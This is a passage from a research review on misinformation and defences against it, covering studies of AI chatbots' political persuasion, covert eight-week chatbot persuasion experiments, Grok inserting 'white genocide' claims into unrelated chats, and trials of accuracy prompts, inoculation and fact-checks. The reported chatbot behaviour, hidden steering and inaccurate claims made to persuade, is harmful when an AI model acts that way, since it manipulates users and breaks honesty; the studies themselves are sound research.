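If a weekly story adds 0.1 points and half of the increase fades each week, the total never exceeds 0.2 points. If only 5% fades each week, the total approaches 2 points. Budak and colleagues think that effects on attitudes and beliefs usually fade quickly, so they expect little to build up in people who rarely see false news. Heavy consumers have less time to forget between stories. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* found no effect of repeated headlines on COVID-19 vaccination plans, but it also suggests that sustained contact may be more dangerous than single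 exposures.

Both sides take effects on trust seriously. Budak and colleagues accept that the mere presence of misinformation online could make people trust institutions less, especially if they overestimate how much there is. The National Academies committee cites evidence that many people are becoming unsure what to believe and more sceptical of all new information. Such people may doubt a true warning about their water as readily as a false one, and a survey that counts only false beliefs will not detect that doubt.

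Most of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe, and effects could be larger in countries with little independent news or weaker moderation. Of the 3.2 million hours that Facebook spent finding and dealing with false or misleading content in 2020, only 13% went to countries outside the United States. The type of effect may also differ between countries. In an American experiment, giving up Facebook did not measurably change people's hostility towards the other party, but in Bosnia and Herzegovina it made people's views of other ethnic groups less positive, perhaps because they lost contact with members of those groups.

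### Recent studies and missing data

In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) compared the time Americans spent on Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram with their ability to tell true claims from false ones. They surveyed people repeatedly around the 2020 election and during the pandemic, and had tracking data from the devices of 624 people in one group and 1,010 in the other. The claims came from stories that had recently attracted a lot of attention on social media. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, people scored about 0.75.

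Tracked time on the platforms had no significant relationship with these scores. People who reported using YouTube more did slightly better in both groups, but the tracking data did not confirm this, and people often misreport their own use. The result is good evidence against the idea that social media generally makes people worse at judging news. It is weaker evidence about disinformation, because an hour of cookery videos counts the same as an hour in a group that spreads conspiracy theories. The participants had also agreed to let a company track them, and people who distrust institutions may be less likely to do that.

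Although this study came out in September 2026, its data end in June 2021, and the other platform records described here are no more recent. Together they provide little evidence about how false claims have spread on Twitter since it became X, or on the smaller platforms with looser rules, such as Rumble and Truth Social, that Li and colleagues would like to see studied.

Newer data are hard to get. Budak and colleagues report that platforms are increasingly restricting researchers' access, and McLoughlin and colleagues say such restrictions make it difficult to study how ranking algorithms spread outrage. Even researchers who do get access often cannot let others check their work. Meta, which owns Facebook, prohibits McLoughlin and colleagues from publishing the link data or the output of their analysis, so they could release only their code. Facebook also adds random noise to the data to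 protect users' privacy, so the team could not directly test whether outrage was more strongly linked to sharing for unreliable sites than for reliable ones.

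## Experiments on personalised and AI-written persuasion

The records that platforms keep on their users also let advertisers choose who sees which message. A campaign could describe the Hillside water tests to one parent as a danger to children and to another as a waste of money. Many people fear that such tailoring, especially by AI systems that have a lot of data about their users, could make disinformation far more persuasive. To test this, researchers need to compare a tailored message with a good message written for everyone. Outperforming a message tailored to the wrong person is easier and shows much less.

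### Personality and Facebook advertisements

Matz, Kosinski and colleagues (2017), in *Psychological Targeting as an Effective Approach to Digital Mass Persuasion*, reported three advertising campaigns that reached more than 3.5 million people. They inferred personality from Facebook Likes. For example, people who liked "Stargate" tended to be introverted, and those who liked "Making People Laugh" tended to be extraverted.

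In the first campaign, 3.1 million women saw advertisements for a beauty retailer written for either introverts or extraverts. Women were 1.54 times as likely to buy something if the advertisement matched their presumed personality, but purchases were rare, at about 15 in 100,000 women after a matching advertisement and 10 in 100,000 after a mismatched one. Matching made no difference to clicks. In the second campaign, for a crossword app, matching increased installations only among people who prefer the familiar to the new.

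Neither of the first two campaigns included an advertisement written for everyone. The third, for a puzzle game with a mostly introverted audience, compared the company's usual advertisement, which was written for everyone and promised "intense action", with a tailored one that offered a way to wind down after a hard day. The installation rate was 0.32% with the usual advertisement and 0.37% with the tailored one. The tailored advertisement may simply have been better, although further analysis by Matz and colleagues suggests that this is not the whole explanation.

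Eckles and colleagues criticised the design because Facebook's software, not the researchers, decided which members of an audience saw each advertisement. The software looks for people likely to respond, so two advertisements can end up in front of different kinds of people. Suppose that keen shoppers buy 0.05% of the time and other women 0.005%, whichever advertisement they see. If keen shoppers make up 20% of those who see the matching advertisement and 10% of those who see the other, the purchase rates are:

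Matching: 0.2 × 0.05% + 0.8 × 0.005% = 0.014%

Mismatched: 0.1 × 0.05% + 0.9 × 0.005% = 0.0095%

The matching advertisement would seem about 1.5 times as effective, although the two were equally persuasive. In *Reply to Eckles et al*, Matz and colleagues accept that this problem can threaten field studies in general but think it unlikely to explain their results. The pattern of their results is some evidence against it, because software that found keener shoppers for one advertisement would normally raise its sales among introverts and extraverts alike, unless it sorted the two audiences differently.

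Later work has supported the general criticism. *The A-B Test Deception* calls the problem divergent delivery, and the American Marketing Association's *Can You Trust Your Ad Data?* (2025) describes a demonstration of it in a real test. A company can still use such tests to find out which advertisement will do better on the same platform, but they can't show that the wording was the reason.

### A model that knew its opponent

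Researchers avoid this problem when they choose which message each person receives. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), Francesco Salvi and three colleagues had 820 people debate online with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4 model. Some of the human and AI opponents received personal details about the participant, such as age, gender and political affiliation. According to the review *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), participants did not know which kind of opponent they had.

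When GPT-4 had participants' personal details, the odds that they would agree more with their opponent were 81.7% higher than in debates between two people. If a human opponent had a 50% chance of success, GPT-4's chance would be about 65%. Without the details, the odds were only 21.3% higher, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.31). Human debaters did no better with the details than without them.

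The experiment had only about 150 debates in each condition, so the confidence interval for the 81.7% estimate is wide, from 26% to 161%. A much larger set of experiments suggests that personal details usually have a smaller effect.

### What made chatbots persuasive

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults to test how well 19 language models, including GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3, could persuade people to take particular positions on 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The average effect was 9.4 points, compared with people who had no persuasive conversation.

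Some models received the person's explanation of their own view and, in later experiments, also details such as age, education and party. The table compares the benefit of this information with that of other changes.

| Change | Extra persuasion, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Giving the model personal information | 0.43 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence | 2.29 |
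| Using a second model to pick the most persuasive reply, with open models | 2.32 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.63 |
| Using a newer version of GPT-4o | 3.50 |

Personal information never added more than one point, whichever method the researchers used. This may be because people reveal what matters to them as they talk. A Hillside parent who mentions her son's stomach trouble gives the chatbot more information than her age or party would.

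Wrong guesses about a reader can also cancel the benefit of right ones. In two studies of donation appeals, *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) found that messages personalised for the recipient raised more money than general ones in one study but not in the other. Messages personalised for the wrong kind of person did worse than general ones. If a right guess adds 1 point and a wrong guess costs 2, personalising helps only when the chance p of guessing right satisfies:

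p × 1 > (1 − p) × 2

In this example, p must be above two-thirds.

In the 2025 experiments, instructions that led models to make more checkable claims also made them more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. Conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained.

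The most persuasive models were often less accurate. Overall, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an automated check that agreed well with professional fact-checkers. But when the newer GPT-4o was told to concentrate on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive conversations, which moved people by 15.9 points, models made about 22 claims per conversation, and 30% of these were inaccurate.

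The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people. When one model, Llama 3.1 405B, was told to use made-up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. A model that has to supply many facts quickly may run out of accurate ones.

### Experiments with newer models

Three 2026 experiments tested newer models. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in a study of 19,145 people: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3, xAI's Grok 4, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5. Support for letting illegal immigrants qualify for lower college fees rose 20.3 points after conversations with the chatbots, compared with 13.5 points after a video of a human advocate. Part of the gap may come from the time people spent, since the video lasted a minute at most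 and the chatbots typically wrote more than 600 words.

Chen and colleagues also found that telling a model to focus on facts does not always make it more persuasive. The instruction raised the effect of Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 17.4 to 20.3 points but reduced that of GPT-5 from 20.4 to 11.0.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with people in 18,978 conversations. The models were Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4.20, GPT-5.4, ChatGPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. In the first two studies, the models moved opinions by 13.9 points on average. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3. After coaching, the debaters reached 9.7, a gain that could be due to chance.

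The models wrote about 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When the researchers limited the models to human length and speed, their advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. Five to ten months later, the models' effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 and the human effect from 7.3 to 0.4.

Chatbots can also change what people do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, had models including GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions. Talking to a model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other. Using facts and evidence was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. The increase in signing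 came mostly from people who already supported the cause.

These three experiments did not set out to test personalisation, so the estimate of 0.43 points still comes from models released by spring 2025.

### Telling people that the model is biased

A chatbot may also persuade people because it seems politically neutral. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans who held a misconception about economics discussed it with GPT-4.1. The misconceptions included the idea that tax cuts pay for themselves, a claim Republicans tend to favour, and the idea that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing, a claim Democrats tend to favour. The model was instructed to argue for the consensus among economists without inventing evidence.

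Before the conversation, some participants read that the model's training data leaned towards the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added facts about Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Republicans read about his donations to Democrats and saw a picture of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats read about his donation to Donald Trump's inauguration and saw one of him with Trump.

Without a warning, agreement with the misconception fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. With the strongest warning it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% smaller drop, and the share of people who gave up the misconception entirely was 22% instead of 34%. A general statement that AI systems can be biased made almost no difference, so the effect depended on the link to the other party. The effect did not differ significantly between Democrats and Republicans.

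The warned participants wrote more and argued back more, which counts against the idea that they used the party label as a quick reason to ignore the model. They may have been defending their side, as theories of motivated reasoning predict, but it is also reasonable to question a speaker more closely after hearing that the speaker is biased. In this case, the warning made people less likely to accept accurate information.

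A warning about intent can have a larger effect. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some of 3,208 Americans that people can instruct AI models to persuade and that the models may present information selectively. This cut belief change by 48%. By contrast, *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage* found that pop-up warnings did not remove the advantage of matching political advertisements to people's personalities.

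### Arguments and shortcuts

A chatbot that makes 37 claims in one conversation could persuade in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one point that matters to a particular reader. Readers might also use a mental shortcut and take the number of claims as a sign that the case is strong. The data from the contest with debaters are not enough to tell which of these explanations are right.

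Some of that data suggests that participants used a mental shortcut. The total number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness between conditions, while the number of accurate claims explained 75%. Participants were also barely more likely to suspect their partner of making things up when more of the claims were false (r = 0.05). But someone who believes a false statistic may still be weighing the argument rather than relying on a shortcut. The Hillside parents also reason from false evidence when they trust a nurse who does not exist.

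Other results suggest that the content of the arguments matters. Slowing the models down lowered participants' ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, roughly twice the drop in how understood they felt. Opinions that people form without much thought tend to fade faster, yet over time the models kept at least as large a share of their effect as the human persuaders did. The slower models made about 12 claims, a third as many as the faster ones, but had about 70% of the faster models' effect, so the first dozen claims produced most of the effect.

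Citing authorities seems to matter less than the number of claims. In Chen and colleagues' conversations, models that used more named sources and statistics did not change minds more. Urging people to act was most strongly linked with persuasion, but a model may do this mainly when someone already seems convinced. The chatbot's apparent neutrality is a more important source cue, since a warning about party bias reduced its persuasive effect by more than a quarter, though most of the effect remained.

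Familiar appeals to identity and emotion gave no clear advantage. In the 2025 experiments, telling the model to recast a position in terms of the reader's moral values worked worse than simply telling it to be persuasive. In the petition experiments, appeals to emotion and identity both increased signing, but all eight strategies had similar effects. The many identity cues in the covert Reddit comments may therefore have added little.

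### Attention in surveys and in ordinary use

In nearly all of these experiments, researchers paid people to discuss a political subject with a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The results measure the effects of these conversations, but not how often people have them outside the studies.

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 registered voters in three American states a chatbot running on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. For eight weeks, some participants' chatbots argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever there was a natural opening. Another group used an ordinary chatbot for eight weeks and then had one openly persuasive conversation in a survey.

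The hidden persuasion shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, and the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. In a vote on a monthly payment of $1,500, these would be shifts of about 1 and 21 percentage points, though the 1-point shift could be due to chance.

Part of the reason is that the message reached few people. After five weeks, the subject had come up for only a third of the people with the persuasive chatbot. The researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings, but 40% still never encountered it. The hidden instructions raised the share of people who had at least one persuasive conversation by 51 percentage points. If those conversations had been as persuasive as the one in the survey, the average effect would have been:

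0.51 × 0.36 = 0.18 standard deviations

The actual effect was less than a fifth of this, so the conversations themselves were also less persuasive. In a typical hidden attempt, the chatbot wrote 54 words about basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Some of the effect may also have faded before the final survey, although people with more openings for the subject were no more persuaded.

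People rarely ask chatbots about politics. Elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, according to Anthropic figures cited by Velez and colleagues. A company could have its chatbot raise the subject more often, but users might notice. In May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and the press reported it. Even in the much subtler experiment, participants rated the persuasive chatbot as slightly more biased and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it.

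The experiment could understate how far a determined company might shift opinions, because the researchers gave the models deliberately mild instructions and did not train them to persuade. It could also overstate the effect, because the researchers paid people to use the chatbot and chose an issue on which opinions should be easy to change. An effect of 0.034 standard deviations could still matter in a very close vote if it held for an issue where people already had firm views.

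## Trials of defences

Warning people that a chatbot is biased can make them less willing to accept accurate information, and other defences against disinformation carry a similar risk. If a lesson led Hillside parents to reject the water company's genuine test results along with the false message, it would not have made them better at telling true claims from false ones. The lesson would still appear successful in a trial that included only false claims.

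Trials can also make a defence look worse than it is. Van der Linden and colleagues point out that showing people more false claims than true ones can itself make them sceptical, so some of the doubt that researchers attribute to a defence may come from their choice of headlines.

### Reminders about accuracy

Accuracy prompts should help people who share false stories because they did not consider whether the stories were true. In the usual version, as Pennycook and Rand describe it, a researcher asks people to rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline, sometimes on the pretext of testing it for another study. The researcher then asks which of several other headlines they would share. The prompt contains no information about those headlines, so it can help only people who already know enough to doubt the false ones.

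*Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach* pools 20 American experiments in which prompts made people more discerning about what they would share, mainly by making them less willing to share false headlines. Eight of the experiments included attention checks. Sharing discernment rose by 0.039 among the two-thirds of participants who passed at least half of the checks, and by 0.007 among the rest, an increase that could easily be due to chance. The checks came after the prompt, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments themselves. Still, prompts may work less well in practice, because people scrolling through a feed may be more like the inattentive third.

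The average effect of accuracy nudges is small, and replications have had mixed results. *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?* repeated a well-known experiment with COVID-19 headlines and found no significant effect among the first 701 people (p = 0.67). After the researchers added 882 more, they found a small effect (p = 0.017). Testing twice makes a false positive more likely, and this p-value is not adjusted for that.

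A longer dispute concerned whether the prompts worked on American Republicans. In 2022 a group led by the psychologist Sander van der Linden wrote to the journal *Psychological Science* that the prompts had "little to no effect" on them. Van der Linden, Jay Van Bavel and Steve Rathje later agreed to an adversarial collaboration, in which they would analyse the same data together with Pennycook, Rand and Cameron Martel, who had defended the prompts (Fleischman, 2024, *Collaboration finds accuracy 'nudges' decrease misinformation-sharing on both sides*).

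In *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*, the two teams combined 21 experiments with 27,828 people and analysed them in 70 ways, varying how they defined a Republican, whom they excluded and which prompts they counted. Prompts improved sharing discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, though in half of them the improvement was significantly larger among Democrats. The analyses are not independent confirmations because they use the same experiments, but their agreement means that the result for Republicans does not depend on one debatable choice.

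According to Fleischman, prompts reduced the sharing of falsehoods by 3.3% to 14.6% among Republicans and by 7.6% to 19.1% among Democrats. Even with the largest reductions, more than 80% of the sharing continued in both parties.

The teams still disagree about whether prompts work less well for Republicans than for Democrats. The analyses that van der Linden's team had named in advance as most central mostly supported its view that the gap is real. Pennycook considers the evidence ambiguous and thinks any gap must be hard to detect.

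Evidence from outside the United States is mixed. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in 16 countries in which prompts improved sharing intentions in some countries, but not in those where people more often believed misinformation. In another study, prompts had no effect on American conservatives or on Spanish far-right voters. The effect may also be brief. One prompt led Twitter users to share higher-quality news for 24 hours, but in another study the effect seemed to wear off after people had judged several headlines.

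*Examining accuracy-prompt efficacy in combination with using colored borders* tested prompts in a more realistic feed. The prompts improved the quality of the news people shared without changing how often they shared other posts or "liked" things, which is an advantage for platforms.

### Inoculation games and videos

Inoculation is named after vaccination. People receive a warning that someone may try to mislead them, a weakened example, and an explanation of what is wrong with it. Some inoculations deal with a single claim, but most recent ones teach techniques used in many claims, such as emotional manipulation or false logic. In the online game *Bad News*, players learn these techniques by taking the role of someone who spreads misinformation.

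The game might also weaken the influence of identity cues. In *Gamified inoculation reduces susceptibility to misinformation from political ingroups* (Traberg, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2024), 657 people rated the reliability of headlines before and after playing. The false headlines were not about politics, but some carried the name of a left-leaning American outlet, such as the *New York Times*, and others carried the name of a right-leaning one, such as Fox News. The table gives the average ratings of false headlines, where lower is better.

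| Outlet named on the false headline | Before the game | After the game |
|---|---|---|
| One on the reader's political side | 3.36 | 2.72 |
| One on the other side | 3.02 | 2.50 |
| None | 2.91 | 2.24 |

Belief in false headlines fell after the game, regardless of the source shown. Belief in true headlines fell much less (0.11 standard deviations, against 0.55 for false ones), so discernment improved. The difference between outlets on the reader's own side and outlets on the other side shrank only from 0.34 to 0.22, and the gap between an own-side outlet and no outlet went from 0.45 to 0.48. But Traberg and colleagues report that the advantage of the reader's own side had disappeared, because the difference between the two sides' outlets was no longer statistically significant. The game seems to have lowered belief in false headlines generally and left the effect of the identity cue mostly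 intact. Everyone in the experiment played, so some of the drop may come from rating headlines a second time, just after a game about deception.

Critics have asked whether such games teach anything except suspicion. In 2023, researchers used signal detection methods to reanalyse five studies of two inoculation games. When the true and false headlines were comparable, players had not become better at telling them apart, only more likely to answer "false". Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a significant challenge and describes a wider doubt about whether misinformation has reliable surface signs.

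In response, supporters of inoculation reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 people in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025). They found that both games and videos helped people tell reliable news from unreliable news without making them more sceptical overall. Van der Linden, a co-author, helped to develop several of these inoculations, but the analysis is far larger than the earlier one.

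Part of the disagreement may come from different meanings of "unreliable". Much inoculation research has asked people to recognise manipulation in invented posts that make no true or false claim. A person can become very good at this without getting any better at recognising falsehoods. To separate the two skills, Pennycook, Berinsky and colleagues (2024), in *Inoculation and accuracy prompting increase accuracy discernment in combination but not alone*, ran five studies with 7,286 people. They used true and false headlines based on real news and varied whether each was emotionally manipulative.

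A video about emotional manipulation helped people to recognise it, as in earlier research, but did not help them to tell true headlines from false ones. That fits the finding that emotional wording makes false claims less believable, since readers who already distrust emotional headlines gain little from a warning about them. Pairing the video with an accuracy prompt did help people to tell the headlines apart, by increasing their belief in the true ones. The prompt may have kept viewers from treating emotional language as proof that a headline was false.

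Other tests have found modest gains at best. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* reports that an inoculation about accuracy made people slightly better at spotting false statements in favour of delaying climate action (an effect of 0.11). The inoculation did not improve their judgement of true statements, or of false statements that supported climate action. A meta-analysis, *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, found that inoculation made people more discerning about what they would share, by 0.18 standard deviations.

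### Inoculation outside the laboratory

Google has shown inoculation videos to millions of people, and a trial on YouTube found that a video shown as an advertisement improved viewers' recognition of manipulation techniques. That trial could not measure what viewers later watched or shared. Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025), in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour*, tried to measure sharing on Twitter, now X. In 2021 and 2022 they bought advertisements aimed at 967,640 users, most of whom followed accounts that had posted misinformation. They intended to show some users a 30-second video about emotional manipulation and others a video about how children learn.

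The inoculation made no visible difference. In the first study, about 0.47% of the posts with links in each group led to an unreliable site. But because of its privacy rules, Twitter showed the advertisements to only some of the people on the researchers' lists, and the researchers could not find out which ones. They estimate that about 7.5% of the people they targeted saw a video.

A calculation shows how much that matters. Suppose the video made its viewers share 10% fewer unreliable links, which would be a good result for half a minute's work. The group as a whole would share:

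0.075 × 10% = 0.75% fewer

The two groups' rates of sharing unreliable links already differed by about 0.9%, with the inoculated group slightly higher, so the trial could not have detected an effect of that size. It therefore provides no evidence that the video works and only very weak evidence that it fails. Roozenbeek and colleagues also show that they could get significant effects in opposite directions, depending on whether they compared an hour, a day or two days on either side of the campaign. They had planned further trials, but lost their contacts in Twitter's advertising department after Elon Musk bought the company.

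Estimates of how long inoculation lasts also vary. Van der Linden and colleagues cite studies in which the effects lasted at least a week, and three months or more when people received reminders. Earlier research on the video used in the Twitter trial found that even the ability to recognise manipulation had faded within 48 hours.

### Teaching the strategies that false claims share

Inoculations usually teach a handful of techniques that researchers have picked. Guo and colleagues instead based a briefing on their map of the strategies used in fact-checked claims. It explained 13 groups of strategies, how common each is and which tend to appear together, and gave readers three claims to practise on. One version also reminded readers that a persuasive strategy does not prove a claim false.

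Researchers randomly assigned 749 American adults to receive the briefing with the reminder, the briefing alone, the reminder alone, an accuracy prompt or nothing. Everyone then rated how believable 20 claims were on a seven-point scale. Seven of the claims were true, and the other 13 were false claims about recent events written by a language model.

The full briefing did not significantly improve discernment overall. The gap between ratings of true and false claims was 0.23 points wider than among people who received nothing (p = 0.39). It was 0.42 points wider on claims that participants described as unfamiliar, with an interval from 0.03 to 0.80, but only 0.04 points wider on familiar claims. Guo and colleagues' preplanned test of familiarity was highly significant (p = 0.0004). The accuracy prompt produced no detectable gain on either measure. This makes sense for unfamiliar claims,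 since reminding people to use their knowledge is little help when they have none about the claim.

There are reasons to treat the 0.42 with caution. Participants reported their familiarity after the briefing, which may have influenced their answers. Only 85% of people finished the strategy briefings, compared with 92% in the other groups, so those who finished may have been more motivated. People also seldom seemed to use what they had learned. When explaining their ratings of false claims, those who had read the full briefing named one of its strategies 4.1% of the time, compared with 1.3% for people who had no briefing.

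Belief in true claims did not fall. It averaged between 5.08 and 5.09 in all five groups, which is encouraging, but outside a trial even a tiny fall would matter. The full briefing lowered belief in false claims by 0.23 points. If 5% of the claims a person meets are false, and a point of misplaced doubt is as bad as a point of misplaced belief, the benefit disappears once belief in true claims falls by:

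(0.05 × 0.23) / 0.95 = 0.012 points

The trial could rule out a fall of 0.3 standard deviations, but not one this small. Someone who thinks believing a lie does far more harm than doubting a truth would accept a larger fall.

The reminder mattered more for Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the language models that Guo and colleagues tested on the same claims. Without any briefing, the gap between its ratings of true and false claims was 0.88. With the strategies alone, the gap halved to 0.44 because the model rated true claims as less believable. With the reminder added, the gap grew to 1.96 on claims for which the model reported having no facts to go on. A platform that gave its automated checker only a list of suspicious techniques could end up flagging accurate posts.

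A longer course might teach people more than a briefing. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 28 media literacy programmes about health, in which those lasting five hours or more were more likely to work than those lasting under an hour. Few adults will take a five-hour course unless a school or an employer requires it.

### Correcting a claim after people have met it

Debunking supplies a missing fact, so it suits people who accepted a false claim because they lacked that fact. The Hillside water company could reply that the failed tests measured colour and that the water was safe to drink. According to van der Linden and colleagues, corrections work best when they explain in detail why the claim is wrong. Their tone makes little difference. Fact-checks have worked in countries as different as Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom.

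False claims usually keep some influence after they are corrected, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In *Don't believe them! Reducing misinformation influence through source discreditation* (Ecker, Prike and colleagues, 2024), 292 people read invented news articles. One quoted a researcher who claimed that a blood-pressure drug also relieved the symptoms of menopause. In some versions, a gynaecologist then said that the claim was false, that the researcher had hidden funding from the manufacturer, or both. Participants later answered questions that depended on the claim without asking about it directly, such as whether health insurance should pay for the drug.

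Exposing the researcher's conflict of interest reduced people's reliance on the claim. Correcting the claim reduced their reliance more, and doing both reduced it most. In a second experiment, pointing to a poor track record was less effective against a news outlet than against a person. The articles were not about politics, so the experiments do not show whether people would give up a favourite politician's claim as easily.

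One explanation for continued influence is memory. People may never fit the correction into their picture of events, or may remember the claim and forget the correction. Another is that they trust the original source more, and that can be reasonable. Suppose a Hillside parent starts at 50%, thinks nurses are right about water 80% of the time and thinks the company is right 70% of the time. After hearing the nurse's warning and the company's denial, she should put the chance that the water is unsafe at:

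(0.8 × 0.3) / (0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.24 / 0.38 = 63%

If she then learns that the nurse does not exist, the company's denial is the only evidence left and the figure drops to 30%. That is a good reason to expose a false source as well as the false claim.

People also tend to forget corrections, so repeating them is probably worthwhile. Van der Linden and colleagues cite a study in which corrections were still partly effective after up to two years. Interventions against conspiracy beliefs have a small effect on average. *The effectiveness of interventions addressing conspiracy beliefs* pooled results from 27,996 people and found an average effect of 0.16 standard deviations. The effect rose above 0.3 for the best-designed interventions, which checked specific claims and addressed beliefs that people held.

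Researchers still dispute whether corrections of science misinformation work on average. Man-pui Sally Chan and Dolores Albarracín pooled experiments on misinformation about science and concluded that debunking it does not work on average. Butler and colleagues replied that corrections are effective, and Chan and Albarracín (2025) defended their analysis in *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*. Albarracín also co-wrote the American Psychological Association's statement, which describes debunking as generally effective.

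Fact-checks may also make people doubt true claims. Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, showed 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong posts that contained a fact-check, tips for spotting fake news, or news coverage of misinformation. Almost all of these reduced belief in false claims, but they also reduced belief in true ones. The effects were clear in the United States and Poland and mostly insignificant in Hong Kong. Gentler versions, such as a fact-check that focused on the claim instead of blaming the speaker, reduced belief in true claims by about as much.

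### Who should deliver a correction

In 2010 Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that correcting the claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction strengthened the belief among some conservatives, which they called a backfire effect. For some years, people who wanted to correct political falsehoods worried about making things worse. Later studies mostly failed to find the effect, even on very divisive issues, and a 2020 review concluded that it is not robust. Van der Linden and colleagues call it "fairly rare".

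Corrections seem most likely to backfire when they come from a political opponent. Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, tested this with 216 Americans and two invented fact-checkers. They described the "Blue" one as leaning liberal and often calling conservative politicians' statements false, and the "Red" one as the reverse. Participants rated the accuracy of political headlines on a seven-point scale. The table shows their average ratings of the false headlines.

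| False headline | No fact-checker | Fact-checker from the reader's side | Fact-checker from the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congenial | 4.24 | 2.64 | 2.81 |
| Uncongenial | 2.38 | 2.05 | 1.81 |

When a falsehood suited readers' own side, an openly hostile fact-checker reduced belief in it about as much as a friendly one did. Ratings of true headlines did not change significantly. When a falsehood suited the other side, only a fact-checker from that side made a significant difference, because its verdict went against its own interest and was therefore more convincing.

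These effects are large, probably partly because of the design. Every false headline carried a warning and no true one did, so participants could have learned to trust the label without thinking about who had issued it. The warning also appeared with the headline, before participants had time to become attached to the claim.

A preprint by Diego Reinero and colleagues reached a different result. *Partisan Bias Swamps Fact Checks*, a Duke summary by one of the preprint's authors, reports that partisans were more likely to become entrenched in a false belief when members of the other party did the checking. Corrections usually worked, but not well enough to overcome partisan bias, and they sometimes backfired. The effect may depend on whether the opponent is an organisation that applies a label or a person who tells you that you are wrong. Because the two results conflict, a campaigner who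 can choose would do better to find a messenger the audience trusts.

In *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks*, Bruns, Dessart and colleagues (2024) showed 5,228 people in Germany, Greece, Ireland and Poland a misleading article about climate change or COVID-19 vaccines. Some read a warning about misleading strategies beforehand, and others read a correction afterwards. Half of these messages named the European Commission as their source. Naming the Commission made no significant difference overall, but corrections that named it did less to reduce the article's credibility among people who distrusted the EU. The researchers measured trust at the end of the experiment, so the messages may have influenced how much trust people reported.

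### Warning beforehand or correcting afterwards

The same experiment compared the two methods directly. Corrections without a named source reduced the share of people who would pass the article on approvingly by about 9 percentage points, and warnings by about 6. Corrections were also slightly better at reducing agreement with the false claim. Bruns and colleagues describe the advantage as very small, and it depends on everybody reading the correction. Suppose that outside the laboratory a correction reaches one in five of the people who saw the article, while an earlier warning reaches half of them:

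Correction: 0.2 × 9.15 = 1.8 points

Warning: 0.5 × 5.76 = 2.9 points

Warnings given in advance could do more good than corrections, even if they are less effective on each person who reads them. Corrections often don't reach the people they are meant for, because people inclined to believe a false claim tend to avoid reading that it is false. But whoever writes a warning has to guess which deceptions are coming, or make it so general that readers learn little about any of them.

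Researchers have had to compare most defences across trials that used different headlines and measures. *Combating misinformation* avoided this by testing nine well-known defences on 33,233 Americans in the same setting, with true, false and misleading headlines about health and politics. Many different kinds of defence improved discernment, both in what people believed and in what they would share. Defences built on different theories of why people fall for misinformation all did some good, which makes it harder to argue that any one theory must be right.

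### Counter-frames and facts about policy

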